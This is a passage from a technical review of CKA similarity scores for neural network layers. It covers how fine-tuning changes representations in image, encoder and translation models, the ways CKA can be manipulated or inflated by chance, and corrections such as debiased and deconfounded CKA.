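| Linear classifier on an untrained network's activations | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

In ResNet and VGG, the classifier came within about one percentage point of the original accuracy. Most of what the network needed for the first task was still in its activations, but its final layers no longer used it. Compared with a classifier trained before the second task, this classifier relied less on the final layers and more on earlier ones. The researchers also froze the earlier stages at their new weights and retrained only the last few on the first task, which brought accuracy nearly back to its original level.

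The usual fine-tuning setup may cause part of the change in late layers. A new task needs a new head, which starts with random weights, so the first updates to the rest of the network are partly arbitrary. When researchers trained only the new head for up to five passes through the data before training the whole network, the network forgot less of the first task and learned the second about as well.

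A new head can't be the whole explanation, because the higher layers also changed most in a second experiment that kept the same head. In that experiment, based on CIFAR-100, the network sorted images into the same broad groups in both tasks, and only the members of those groups changed. "Medium mammals", for instance, might mean foxes and porcupines in the first task and possums and raccoons in the second.

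Two common remedies for forgetting also kept the late layers more stable. One penalises changes to weights that were important for the first task, and the other mixes some of the old examples into the new training data. The stronger the remedy, the higher the CKA scores of the late layers. But late layers can change a lot without causing forgetting. The researchers constructed a simple model in which the two tasks use completely separate features, and its final weights changed considerably during the second task without affecting its predictions on the first.

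### Learning from a few examples

*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) studies a much shorter kind of fine-tuning. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) trains a network on many small tasks to find starting weights that let it learn a new task from a few examples, in only a few training steps. The paper tests whether the network's features change substantially during these steps or are mostly reused.

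They used a network with four convolutional layers and a head, and tasks that involved sorting images into five unfamiliar classes. The convolutional layers were almost the same before and after adaptation, scoring above 0.9 under CCA, while the head scored below 0.5. CKA gave the same pattern. The third and fourth layers scored slightly lower than the first two, and the researchers suggest that small changes in the first two layers probably compounded in the later ones, as in the six-layer example.

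Freezing the layers during adaptation confirmed that these changes hardly mattered.

| Layers frozen | Accuracy with one example per class | Accuracy with five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| 1 | 46.5% | 63.0% |
| 1 and 2 | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| 1 to 3 | 46.3% | 61.2% |
| 1 to 4 (everything but the head) | 46.3% | 61.0% |

With five examples per class, freezing all four layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, so adaptation in the body helps a little. Both measurements gave similar results early in meta-training, after 10,000 steps. Raghu and colleagues then removed the body's adaptation during meta-training as well. This simplified method reached 46.7% and 61.5% accuracy on the same tasks, and recognised handwritten characters better than MAML did.

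The result is this clear partly because of the setting. Each task has only five training images, one for each of five classes, and a few steps on five images can't change a network very much. The head also has to change, because its five outputs stand for different classes in every task. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about fine-tuning on thousands of images.

Reusing features may not be the best strategy for unfamiliar images either. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a method that adapts the network's body but not its head, outperformed both MAML and the simplified version when the new tasks came from a different dataset. Changing the body can thus help, even if MAML rarely does so.

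Late layers are also the most sensitive to what a network optimises when it trains from scratch. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained image classifiers with different loss functions, the formulas that measure a network's errors during training. CKA showed differences between the resulting networks only in the last few layers. These networks had no pretrained weights to preserve, so the late layers' sensitivity can't just be a side effect of fine-tuning.

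### BERT and its successors

The early evidence on language models comes from BERT-type encoders. In 2020, Wu and colleagues compared ten language models, along with fine-tuned versions, and found that fine-tuning changed higher layers more than lower ones.

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion without CKA, using classifiers trained on the model's activations, representational similarity analysis, and experiments that removed or restricted parts of the model. Fine-tuning mainly affected BERT's top layers, but the depth of the change depended on the task. Learning to parse a sentence's grammar changed most of the model, while learning to answer questions about a passage or judge whether one sentence follows from another changed much less.

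Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) found a different pattern in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, which compared the layers within each fine-tuned model instead of comparing the model with its pretrained version. Across twelve tasks, the early layers of RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, were similar to one another, and so were the later layers, but the two groups had little similarity. The researchers then removed the top few layers of the fine-tuned models without hurting performance.

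A late layer can therefore change a lot in fine-tuning without being necessary for the new task. Once the model has computed its answer, the remaining layers may only have to pass it on. Their representations would then differ greatly from those of the pretrained model, which used the same layers to predict missing words. A low CKA score between a layer before and after fine-tuning shows that the layer no longer does what it did before, but not that the model's new ability is located there.

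A layer that fine-tuning barely changes can still be essential. In Muller and colleagues' experiments on multilingual BERT, resetting the lowest layers before fine-tuning harmed transfer between languages the most.

### Translation models

Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) give much more detailed numbers for a recent generative model in *One Model to Translate Them All?* They fine-tuned all the weights of a separate copy of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which has 36 layers, for each of eight translation directions: from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, and from each of these into English. The training sets ranged from about 5 million to 10 million sentence pairs, so the training was far heavier than in most fine-tuning.

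The researchers ran each sentence and its translation through the model as one text. They averaged the activations over the source tokens and over the translation tokens, then computed CKA with the original model separately for the two sets of averages. Even after training on millions of sentences, layers 0 to 11 were almost perfectly aligned with the original model, with average scores of 0.985 to 0.992. Average scores were 0.92 to 0.96 in layers 12 to 27 and 0.64 to 0.74 in layers 28 to 36.

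In the translated text, much of the late change occurs in the very last layer.

| Translation | Layer 34 | Layer 35 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| English to Bengali | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| English to Tamil | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| English to Telugu | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Hindi to English | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Bengali to English | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
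| Tamil to English | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Telugu to English | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

For translation into Tamil, the score falls from 0.85 to 0.15 in a single layer, compared with a drop of 0.1 to 0.2 in the same layer for translation into English. A likely reason is that the last layer's activations directly determine the next token. Before fine-tuning, the model could hardly translate into the four Indian languages. Fine-tuning raised its BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, from 0.6–5.9 to 12.6–29.2. Its predictions for those languages therefore had to change much more than its predictions for English, which it already wrote well.

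The size of the drop may also depend on where the researchers recorded the activations. Widely used software for running language models applies a final normalisation to the last layer's activations before reporting them, but not to those of earlier layers. If a few very large activations keep the scores of layers 34 and 35 high, normalisation could shrink those activations and expose differences that were already present. Recording layer 36 before normalisation would show whether the change takes place in one layer.

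The averages for larger groups of layers suggest that the change is less confined to the last layers. In translation from English, the translated text scores 0.64 on average over layers 28 to 36. Given the values for the last three layers, layers 28 to 33 would have to average about 0.63, well below layers 34 and 35. The same calculation for translation into English gives about 0.63. Either the representation becomes less similar to the original model's around layer 30 and then more similar again, or the two sets of figures come from different calculations. Scores for every layer would show which explanation is right.

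Source text also shows a different pattern from translated text. When the model translates from English, the English tokens score 0.70 to 0.80 with the original model in layers 34 and 35, lower than the translated tokens in those layers. When it translates into English, the source tokens' scores fall from layer 34 to layer 35 for three of the four languages, but the Bengali score rises from 0.60 to 0.64 before dropping to 0.43. The difference from the original model therefore doesn't always grow with depth.

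Gain and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with one another, because they wanted to merge several by combining their weights. In the last layer, models trained to translate into different languages had an average CKA of 0.10 to 0.25 on the translated text. Models that all translated into English scored 0.78 to 0.89.

The merging results fit these scores. The best merged model for translation into English had an average BLEU score of 22.1, compared with 28.0 to 37.8 for the separate models in their own languages. For translation from English, the best merged model averaged 3.6, barely above the original model's 2.3. Restoring the upper layers of the model trained for the target language improved translation. This resembles the resetting experiments on image networks and supports the view that the late layers' own weights are partly responsible.

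### An early layer that scores 0.99

The translation models also show that a layer can change while its CKA score stays near 1. Gain and colleagues counted language-specific neurons, which are often active in some languages and much less often in others. When the models learned to translate into English, the number for the source text rose from 542 to 1,004 in Hindi and from 950 to 2,562 in Tamil. Most of the increase was near layer 0, where CKA with the original model was about 0.99.

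These findings are compatible because the researchers counted neurons inside the feed-forward steps but computed CKA on the layers' overall activations, which also include what skip connections carry past those steps. A new signal can matter for recognising Tamil words and still account for too little of the variance between sentences to affect CKA.

The layers near the input thus seem to have adapted to languages that the original model handled poorly. These layers changed little when the source language was English, which the model already knew well. Freezing the lowest layers and then fine-tuning on Tamil would show how much the model depends on this adaptation.

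### How far a model has to move

If late layers change because the model has to learn new outputs, they should change less when the model starts closer to the new task. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers mix specialised data into the general text.

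The researchers trained Pythia models from scratch on 128 billion tokens of web text. For some models, code made up 20% of the text from an early point, while the control models continued on web text alone for the same number of tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on 5,000 examples of Python code and used linear CKA to compare the models before and after fine-tuning.

With programming problems as probe data, the final layer changed less during fine-tuning in models that had already seen code in midtraining. This held at 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. After fine-tuning, models with and without midtraining were very similar, so both seem to reach much the same representation, though those without midtraining change more to get there. The effect was weaker when the probe data was ordinary web text, so the amount of change a study finds can depend on its choice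 of inputs, even for the same pair of models. Liu and colleagues present these results as heatmaps, which show the direction of the effect better than its size.

The training method also matters. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. The researchers used Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, the model from the translation study, and selected versions that performed about equally well on the new task. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

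These scores come from CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both representations. It measures whether the closest paragraphs keep the same relationships, and a few distant inputs can't dominate it. The two scores can be compared with each other, but not with the CKA values of the translation models. Shenfeld and colleagues give no breakdown by layer, so their result shows how much a model changes but not which layers change.

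The difference probably comes from the answers the model learns from. Reinforcement learning reinforces answers the model already had some chance of producing, whereas answers supplied to the model can be very unlike its own. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on answers generated by one trained with reinforcement learning, it learned and forgot roughly as much as that model had. Two fine-tuned models with the same architecture and similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how similar they are to the model they both started from.

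In a small image experiment with hundreds of training runs, Shenfeld and colleagues found that changes in a model's representations only moderately predicted how much it had forgotten. The size of the change in activations explained 52% to 55% of the variation in lost accuracy on an old task, while the change in the model's output probabilities on the new task explained 96%. The activation measurements were plain distances, not CKA, but the result is still a reason not to treat a low similarity score as a measure of lost ability.

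### When early layers change most

The clearest exception to the usual pattern is Touchent and de la Clergerie's French medical encoder, in which a period of next-word training mainly affected the lowest eight layers. They compared two continued training runs with each other, rather than one model before and after training. Still, the effect is hard to attribute to differences accumulating from layer to layer, which should make later layers differ more than early ones.

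This encoder was trained on a different objective. The translation models had to process languages that the original model handled poorly, and their lowest layers gained language-specific neurons. In the CIFAR experiments, both tasks used small photographs of the same kind, and the networks mainly had to classify them differently. Late layers may therefore change most when a new task has familiar inputs and new outputs, while unfamiliar inputs or a new objective can also change the early layers.

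The chest X-ray results only partly fit this account. X-rays look very different from ImageNet photographs, and even the first convolution had a CKA of only 0.62 with its pretrained version, but the later stages still changed more. An early change can grow through the network, so these scores don't show whether the late layers had more to learn. Resetting one stage at a time to its pretrained weights and measuring accuracy on X-rays would help separate the two effects.

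## Changing a CKA score without changing the network's behaviour

A CKA score can fall almost to zero between two copies of a layer that are equally useful to the rest of the network, even though researchers usually take a low score as a sign that two layers process their inputs differently. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved this for one simple change to the activations in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They then chose patterns for the CKA heatmaps and trained networks to produce them with little loss of accuracy.

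### Moving a subset of the inputs

Centering removes any shift that all the inputs share. Davari and colleagues asked what happens when only some of the inputs shift, a change they call subset translation. Take a layer's centered activations X and make a copy. In the copy, a fraction ρ of the inputs stay in place, and all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

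CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of the unmoved inputs‖² / (mean squared norm) × √PR

The mean squared norm is the average squared distance of the inputs from the centre. PR is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the layer effectively uses. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component,

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The participation ratio is 1 if a single component holds all the variance, and p if p components share it equally. It is 2 for the four-input square from the worked example, and tripling one neuron's activations lowers it to 1.2.

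The proof uses the copy's Gram matrix. After centering, the unmoved inputs sit at −(1 − ρ)c along the direction of the shift and the others at ρc, each with its old position added. When c is very large, the old positions hardly matter, and the copy has in effect a single component that depends only on which group each input belongs to. CKA then measures how well the original Gram matrix agrees with this division, which depends on how far apart the two groups' means were in X. Because X is centered, the mean of one group determines the mean of the other, so only one appears in the formula. The numerator and denominator both grow with c², so c cancels, as does the direction of the shift.

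The limit is low when the inputs that move did not already stand apart from the rest, but it can be high when they did. For example, if the inputs already form two tight clusters of equal size, moving one cluster further away only enlarges the existing arrangement, and the formula gives 1. For a subset chosen at random from n inputs, the formula gives √PR/(n − 1) on average, whatever the size of the subset.

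### One input among ten thousand

Moving a single input can bring CKA close to 0. Suppose the probe data consist of 10,000 images, the participation ratio is 25, and the copy differs from the original only in the position of one image, which started at an average distance from the centre. Moving that image away from the other 9,999 is equivalent to moving the 9,999 away from it, so the formula applies with ρ = 1/10,000. As the distance grows, CKA falls from 1 towards a limit of 1/9,999 × 1 × 5, or about 0.0005, although the other 9,999 images keep exactly the same positions relative to one another.

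However, the image has to move a long way. The table gives the score at several distances, assuming the image moves in a direction the layer does not otherwise use.

| Distance moved, as a multiple of the typical distance from the centre | CKA with the original |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 |
| Limit | 0.0005 |

Moving a group of images lowers CKA at much shorter distances than moving a single image does. If 100 of the 10,000 images move together by five times the typical distance, CKA falls to about 0.63. Small groups with fairly large activations are therefore a more realistic danger than one extreme image.

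### Why the next layer can ignore the shift

Each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives. Shifting the activations changes this sum by the inner product of the shift and the weights, which is zero if the two are perpendicular. In the simplest case, the next layer gives a neuron zero weight, so that neuron's activation can take any value without affecting the output.

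The same reasoning applies to a linear classifier. If a flat boundary separates two classes, moving a whole class parallel to the boundary keeps every input on the same side and at the same distance from it. Davari and colleagues point out that the same classifier works equally well on both versions of the layer, while CKA between them falls to the limit in the theorem. In a network with skip connections, those connections would also carry the shift past the next layer, so later layers would have to be unaffected by it too.

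Other changes can affect CKA even though the next layer can keep the network's output identical. In the worked example, tripling a neuron gives a CKA of 0.78 with the original square. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses this kind of rescaling to test similarity measures because the two networks are guaranteed to compute the same function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating a feature also changes how much it counts in linear CKA. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026), two versions of a four-neuron representation that differ only in an arbitrary angle can have a CKA of 0.82.

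Davari and colleagues tested a more general kind of rescaling by multiplying artificial activations by random invertible matrices, and CKA dropped to 0 even when the matrices had small entries. The size of the entries doesn't matter, because CKA ignores overall scale. But if their average isn't zero, the matrix stretches one direction far more than the rest, and that direction dominates the score. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether one accepts Kornblith and colleagues' reasons for weighting directions by variance. CKA's sensitivity to subset translation is harder to defend, because a handful of inputs can create the dominant direction.

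### Shifting the activations of a trained network

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with a narrow gap between the cubes, and moved one cube in a random direction. Linear CKA between the original and shifted data quickly fell below 0.2, even though every point kept its neighbours and the cubes stayed apart. Under the theorem, the score approaches about 0.11 as the shift grows.

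CKA with an RBF kernel also fell below 0.2, so the problem is not confined to linear CKA. A very narrow kernel, with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance between points, was unaffected. But a kernel this narrow captures only very local relationships, and Davari and colleagues found it much less informative in general.

They then used the small convolutional network from Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded the activations of the last layer before the output for 10,000 training images and fitted a linear classifier, which labelled about 91% of the images correctly. They then moved the activations for one class in a direction that didn't cross any of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and modified activations soon dropped to 0, while a single classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly from either set. Moving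 the activations for a single image also lowered the score drastically, but only when they were moved relatively far, as the calculation above suggests.

In these tests, the researchers edited stored activations by hand. The tests confirm how CKA responds to a shift, but they don't show that a network would produce one.

### High scores between networks with different features

High CKA scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues trained a network with eight convolutional layers to classify CIFAR-10 images, and trained another copy on the same images with random labels, which it could only memorise. They compared the first network with the second and with an untrained copy, using five seeds. The early layers had relatively high CKA in both comparisons, whether or not the networks shared a seed.

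Yet the filters in the first two layers looked very different in the three networks. Linear classifiers trained on these layers' activations also showed that the features were not equally useful for recognising the images.

The classifiers are better evidence than the appearance of the filters, because filters that look different can still arrange images in similar ways. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so many sets of filters, including random ones, respond strongly to overall brightness and colour. Differences in brightness and colour between photographs may be enough to give early layers a high CKA score.

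This weakens the first claim as it applies to early layers. A high CKA score between two seeds is poor evidence that both networks have learned the same early features unless it clearly exceeds their scores with an untrained network. The result of Kornblith and colleagues meets this condition, so it is less vulnerable to this objection than a high score reported without the comparison.

### Training a network towards a chosen heatmap

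In one experiment, Davari and colleagues changed the networks themselves. They continued training a trained convolutional network to keep its outputs close to the original outputs while bringing its CKA heatmap close to a target. The procedure gave the heatmap goal less weight whenever accuracy on held-out images fell by more than a small tolerance, and more weight otherwise. They measured the resulting heatmaps on test images.

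The table shows accuracy after training towards three targets. The last column is for an eight-block vision transformer, also trained on CIFAR-10.

| Target | Convolutional network, linear CKA | Convolutional network, RBF CKA | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
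| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

Manipulating the linear CKA scores lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, its average accuracy was 65.5% to 66.0% after the manipulations, compared with 66.0% before. Copies trained to produce heatmaps resembling a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword reached 85.3% to 85.7% accuracy.

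They also trained 34-layer ResNets with two, four and five times the standard width to imitate the heatmap of the standard-width network. The structures typical of wide networks disappeared from their heatmaps. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at twice the width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. The new heatmaps still resembled the narrow network's when the researchers switched the probe data to microscope images of tissue, so the effect was not limited to images like those in training. These results fit the earlier finding by Nguyen and colleagues that large networks can do without block structure.

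Davari and colleagues trained the networks to reach their CKA targets without specifying how. In the last hidden layer of the network with uniformly similar layers, they found that the representations of a group of images from a single class had moved away from all the others in one direction. Ordinary gradient descent had produced this subset translation, though only because the training goal rewarded a change in CKA.

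The new scores are arguably correct, because the extra training changed the weights and the layers do arrange the images differently afterwards. Similar accuracy also doesn't prove that the networks work in the same way. But the experiment does show that a network doesn't need a particular heatmap to classify well, and that similar first and last layers don't imply that the layers between them have accomplished little.

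The claim about architectures is the most vulnerable to this result, because it relies heavily on the overall look of heatmaps. The original ViT study also used attention distances and the relative size of each step's contribution, and this experiment affects neither. Making all layers dissimilar lowered the vision transformer's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for the convolutional network under linear CKA. Similarity between layers may therefore be harder to remove from a ViT, although one small network of each kind is weak evidence.

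### Small changes that hardly lower the score

While a few distant inputs can make CKA too low, small changes throughout a layer can leave it close to 1. *The System Prompt Illusion*, from September 2026, gives a bound on how far the score can fall. If E is the difference between a layer's centered activations before and after a change, then

1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖²_F / ‖XᵀX‖_F + smaller terms

The bound contains the square of E because the terms proportional to E appear in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA and cancel. Halving the change therefore reduces the largest possible drop in CKA to about a quarter.

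This can hide a lot. For example, suppose a layer has one active neuron, and training adds a new signal, uncorrelated with the old one, either to that neuron or to a second neuron that was silent before.

| Size of the new signal relative to the old | CKA if added to the same neuron | CKA if placed in a silent neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.99995 |

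A signal in a silent neuron is even harder to detect with CKA than the bound implies, because the drop in CKA depends on the fourth power of the signal's size. Yet the next layer can read this signal more easily than the other signal, because it has a neuron to itself.

*The System Prompt Illusion* also tests real language models, comparing each model's activations on the same queries with and without preliminary instructions, such as to adopt a persona or refuse harmful requests. Across all layers of 14 models, a linear classifier identified the category of instruction from the difference between the two sets of activations with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Its accuracy was above 85% in every layer, compared with 21% by chance. CKA in the same layers ranged from 0.88 to 1.0.

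The classifier saw all 19 instructions during training, combined with different queries, so it may have learned to recognise individual instructions instead of categories. Either way, the instructions had a consistent effect on layers where CKA was nearly perfect. The preprint concludes that the models encode the instructions everywhere but reorganise their processing only where CKA drops. It is also mathematically possible that later layers use a small change that hardly affects CKA.

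This weakness matters most for the claim about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have changed an early layer even if its CKA score is 0.99, as the new language-specific neurons in the translation models illustrate.

### Noise that the network does not use

Unlike subset translation, irrelevant noise can lower CKA without any unusual inputs. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) encountered this problem in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They planned to make recurrent networks solve a task differently from earlier ones by penalising similarity to an earlier network's activations. But a new network could avoid a CKA penalty by reproducing the old solution in a few directions and filling the rest with irrelevant noise.

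Their calculation compares a layer that uses k directions with one that contains the same k signals plus strong random noise in many other neurons. With P inputs, CKA can't exceed roughly √(k/P), even if the second layer reproduces the signals perfectly. For 10 signals and 1,000 inputs, that limit is about 0.1. In the earlier example with 10,000 images and a participation ratio of 25, strong noise would lower the score to about 0.05.

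The result of linear regression depends on which layer predicts the other. The clean layer can't predict the noise, so it predicts the noisy layer very poorly. The noisy layer predicts the clean one perfectly, because regression can give the noisy neurons zero weight. Qian and Pehlevan therefore used this second direction for their penalty. They also state that RSA falls towards zero under noise, but their formula for the version they analyse reduces to the average squared distance between inputs divided by the root mean square of those squared distances. This ratio doesn't shrink as the number of inputs grows.

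The calculation requires noise that outweighs the useful signals, and Qian and Pehlevan don't claim that ordinary training produces such noise. But it shows that two layers can share all the signals their networks use and still have a low score because of activity that neither network uses. That is a reason for caution about very low scores between late layers of networks trained from different seeds, or between language models such as RWKV and Pythia.

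### Whether ordinary training produces such shifts

One objection is that people don't normally train networks to produce a chosen picture in a CKA map. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* describes the manipulations as targeted attacks on the metric. Davari and colleagues concede that some of the problematic changes may never arise in many applications, and say that they don't mean to discredit earlier work. They are most concerned about comparisons of released models whose training procedure is unknown or inconsistent.

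The reply has some force against the chosen heatmaps, because producing them required a special training goal. It is much weaker against subset translation, because ordinary training produced the dominant datapoints in very wide and deep image networks. These datapoints make the low CKA scores between seeds in those networks unreliable, so part of the first claim is unreliable too.

Transformers offer other candidates. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) discusses massive activations, which are extreme values in a few neurons of a language model. They occur at attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of the other tokens' attention. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that vision transformers also have massive activations, and *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) describes image tokens with unusually large activations.

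Whether massive activations distort CKA depends on what each row of the matrix represents. If each row is a token, the tokens with massive activations are distant points of the kind in the theorem. A study that uses only the last token may avoid them.

Massive activations can also raise CKA, as dominant datapoints do within a block. The theorem covers moving inputs in only one of the two layers, but if the same tokens lie far from the rest in both, the score approaches 1 even if everything else differs. Massive activations could therefore make two layers look more similar than they are, or less similar if they occur at different tokens in the two layers. Either error could undermine the claims about architectures and language models.

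These natural shifts also differ from the one in the theorem because the network may need them. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports that masking the massive tokens causes other suitable tokens to become massive in their place, which suggests that massive tokens have a function. A score that reflects them would then measure a real property of the network, but that property concerns only a few tokens and gives little information about how the layer represents the rest.

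Such shifts do not easily explain the layer-matching result for small convolutional networks. If a few extreme images dominated every layer, neighbouring layers would look alike and CKA would mismatch them, but it almost always matched layers correctly.

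## How similar unrelated layers look by chance

Two layers can have a high CKA score without having learned anything in common. With few inputs and wide layers, even random numbers score close to 1. Networks with random weights can also score high because they process the same photographs. Picking the best match from a grid of layers raises the score further. To interpret a score, one has to know what unrelated layers would score under the same conditions.

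### Few inputs and many neurons

Suppose two layers each have p neurons, and their activations on n inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution. The layers are unrelated, but their CKA is still about p/(n + p).

| Neurons per layer | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

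The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each input's inner product with itself. These n entries are all positive and about p in size. The other entries are positive or negative at random, with a typical size of √p. In the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two Gram matrices, the off-diagonal products mostly cancel, but the diagonal ones add up to about np². Each matrix's own sum of squares is about np² + n²p, and dividing np² by this gives p/(n + p).

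Using too few inputs also inflates the scores of layers that really are similar, and it shrinks the differences between scores. If c is the chance level and s is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give, the measured score in this Gaussian setting is about c + (1 − c)s. With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, a true CKA of 0.25 comes out as 0.85 and a true CKA of 0.50 as 0.90.

In real layers, a few directions usually carry much of the variance, which lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA when one randomly shuffles the inputs of one layer. It uses each layer's participation ratio PR, the estimate of how many directions the layer effectively uses:

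average CKA after shuffling = √(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1)

Two layers with 4,096 neurons but a participation ratio of 25 have a chance level of only 0.025 with 1,000 inputs. Estimating the chance level from the number of neurons alone can therefore give a value that is far too high.

The formula multiplies one number from each layer, so a layer with a high participation ratio brightens its whole row or column of the heatmap. Chance similarity can therefore produce stripes, but not a bright diagonal.

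### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal entries and adjusts the centering to match. It averages zero for unrelated layers and can be slightly negative. Kornblith and colleagues added it to a later version of their paper, but other researchers kept publishing results with the ordinary version.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 neurons. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of neurons, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

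They then compared the layers of two convolutional networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same images. Ordinary CKA rose through the layers of both networks, but it also rose when the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. For one type of recording, magnetoencephalography (MEG), the scores were the same with and without shuffling.

Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. For the correctly matched fMRI brain scans, it was small but positive, and it followed the pattern found in earlier research: early visual areas resemble a network's lower layers, and later areas resemble its upper layers. Ordinary CKA had hidden this pattern. For MEG, no similarity remained after debiasing.

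The same problem can arise whenever layers differ in width or in how many directions their activations vary in, although brain scans of 720 images are an extreme case and the study doesn't compare two artificial networks. In a convolutional network, the number of neurons changes from stage to stage, so ordinary CKA can show a trend with depth that comes only from layer size.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

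Even random filters pass similarity from the inputs on to the early layers, and debiasing can't remove it. Comparing the score with one computed on shuffled inputs doesn't solve this problem either, because shuffling destroys that similarity along with everything else the two layers share.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, propose a correction. They compute a Gram matrix K₀ from the inputs, which for images means from the pixels. For each layer, they find the multiple of K₀ that best fits the layer's own Gram matrix K, and subtract it:

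K′ = K − αK₀

They then adjust each remainder slightly to make it a valid Gram matrix again, and compute CKA from the two results. Suppose the input similarities account for 90% of the sum of squares in both layers' Gram matrices, and the remainders are unrelated. Ordinary CKA is then 0.9, even though the layers share only the input similarities, which the subtraction removes.

Cui and colleagues compared the first layers of two pairs of networks. One pair was two random networks, made by adding large random noise to every weight of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The other pair was the pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

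| Networks compared | Ordinary CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned network | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Ordinary CKA is higher for the two random networks than for a network and its fine-tuned version. The correction reverses this order. But the demonstration uses only 20 images and the correction doesn't include debiasing, so part of the remaining 0.43 may come from having so few inputs.

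Cui and colleagues ran a larger test on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, comparing the ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They counted how many of the 50 pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks, which they made by adding noise to the weights or shuffling the weights within each layer.

| Block of the network | Ordinary CKA, noise | Ordinary CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
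|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first two blocks, nearly all the trained pairs are more similar than expected by chance, even under ordinary CKA. The early layers of these networks must therefore have learned something in common, because the images alone don't explain their similarity. In blocks 3 and 4, only the corrected score reliably shows similarity above chance.

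From block 5 on, almost no trained pair stands out from the random pairs under either score. Cui and colleagues suggest that the later layers really differ, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes. The correction may also work less well there, because it assumes that the input similarities add to whatever else a layer represents, which is less plausible after many layers of processing. Subtracting the previous layer's similarities instead of the pixel similarities helped in the deep blocks, but it also removes everything the network has computed up to that point.

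With or without the correction, each layer in five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds was on average most similar to the layer at the same position in another network.

For fine-tuned models, the correction can change the conclusion. One would expect a model to change more during fine-tuning when the new data are less like its original training data. Cui and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a multilingual text model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and an image network on photographs, clip art, sketches or quick drawings. They measured the similarity of two kinds of data by how often a classifier confused them.

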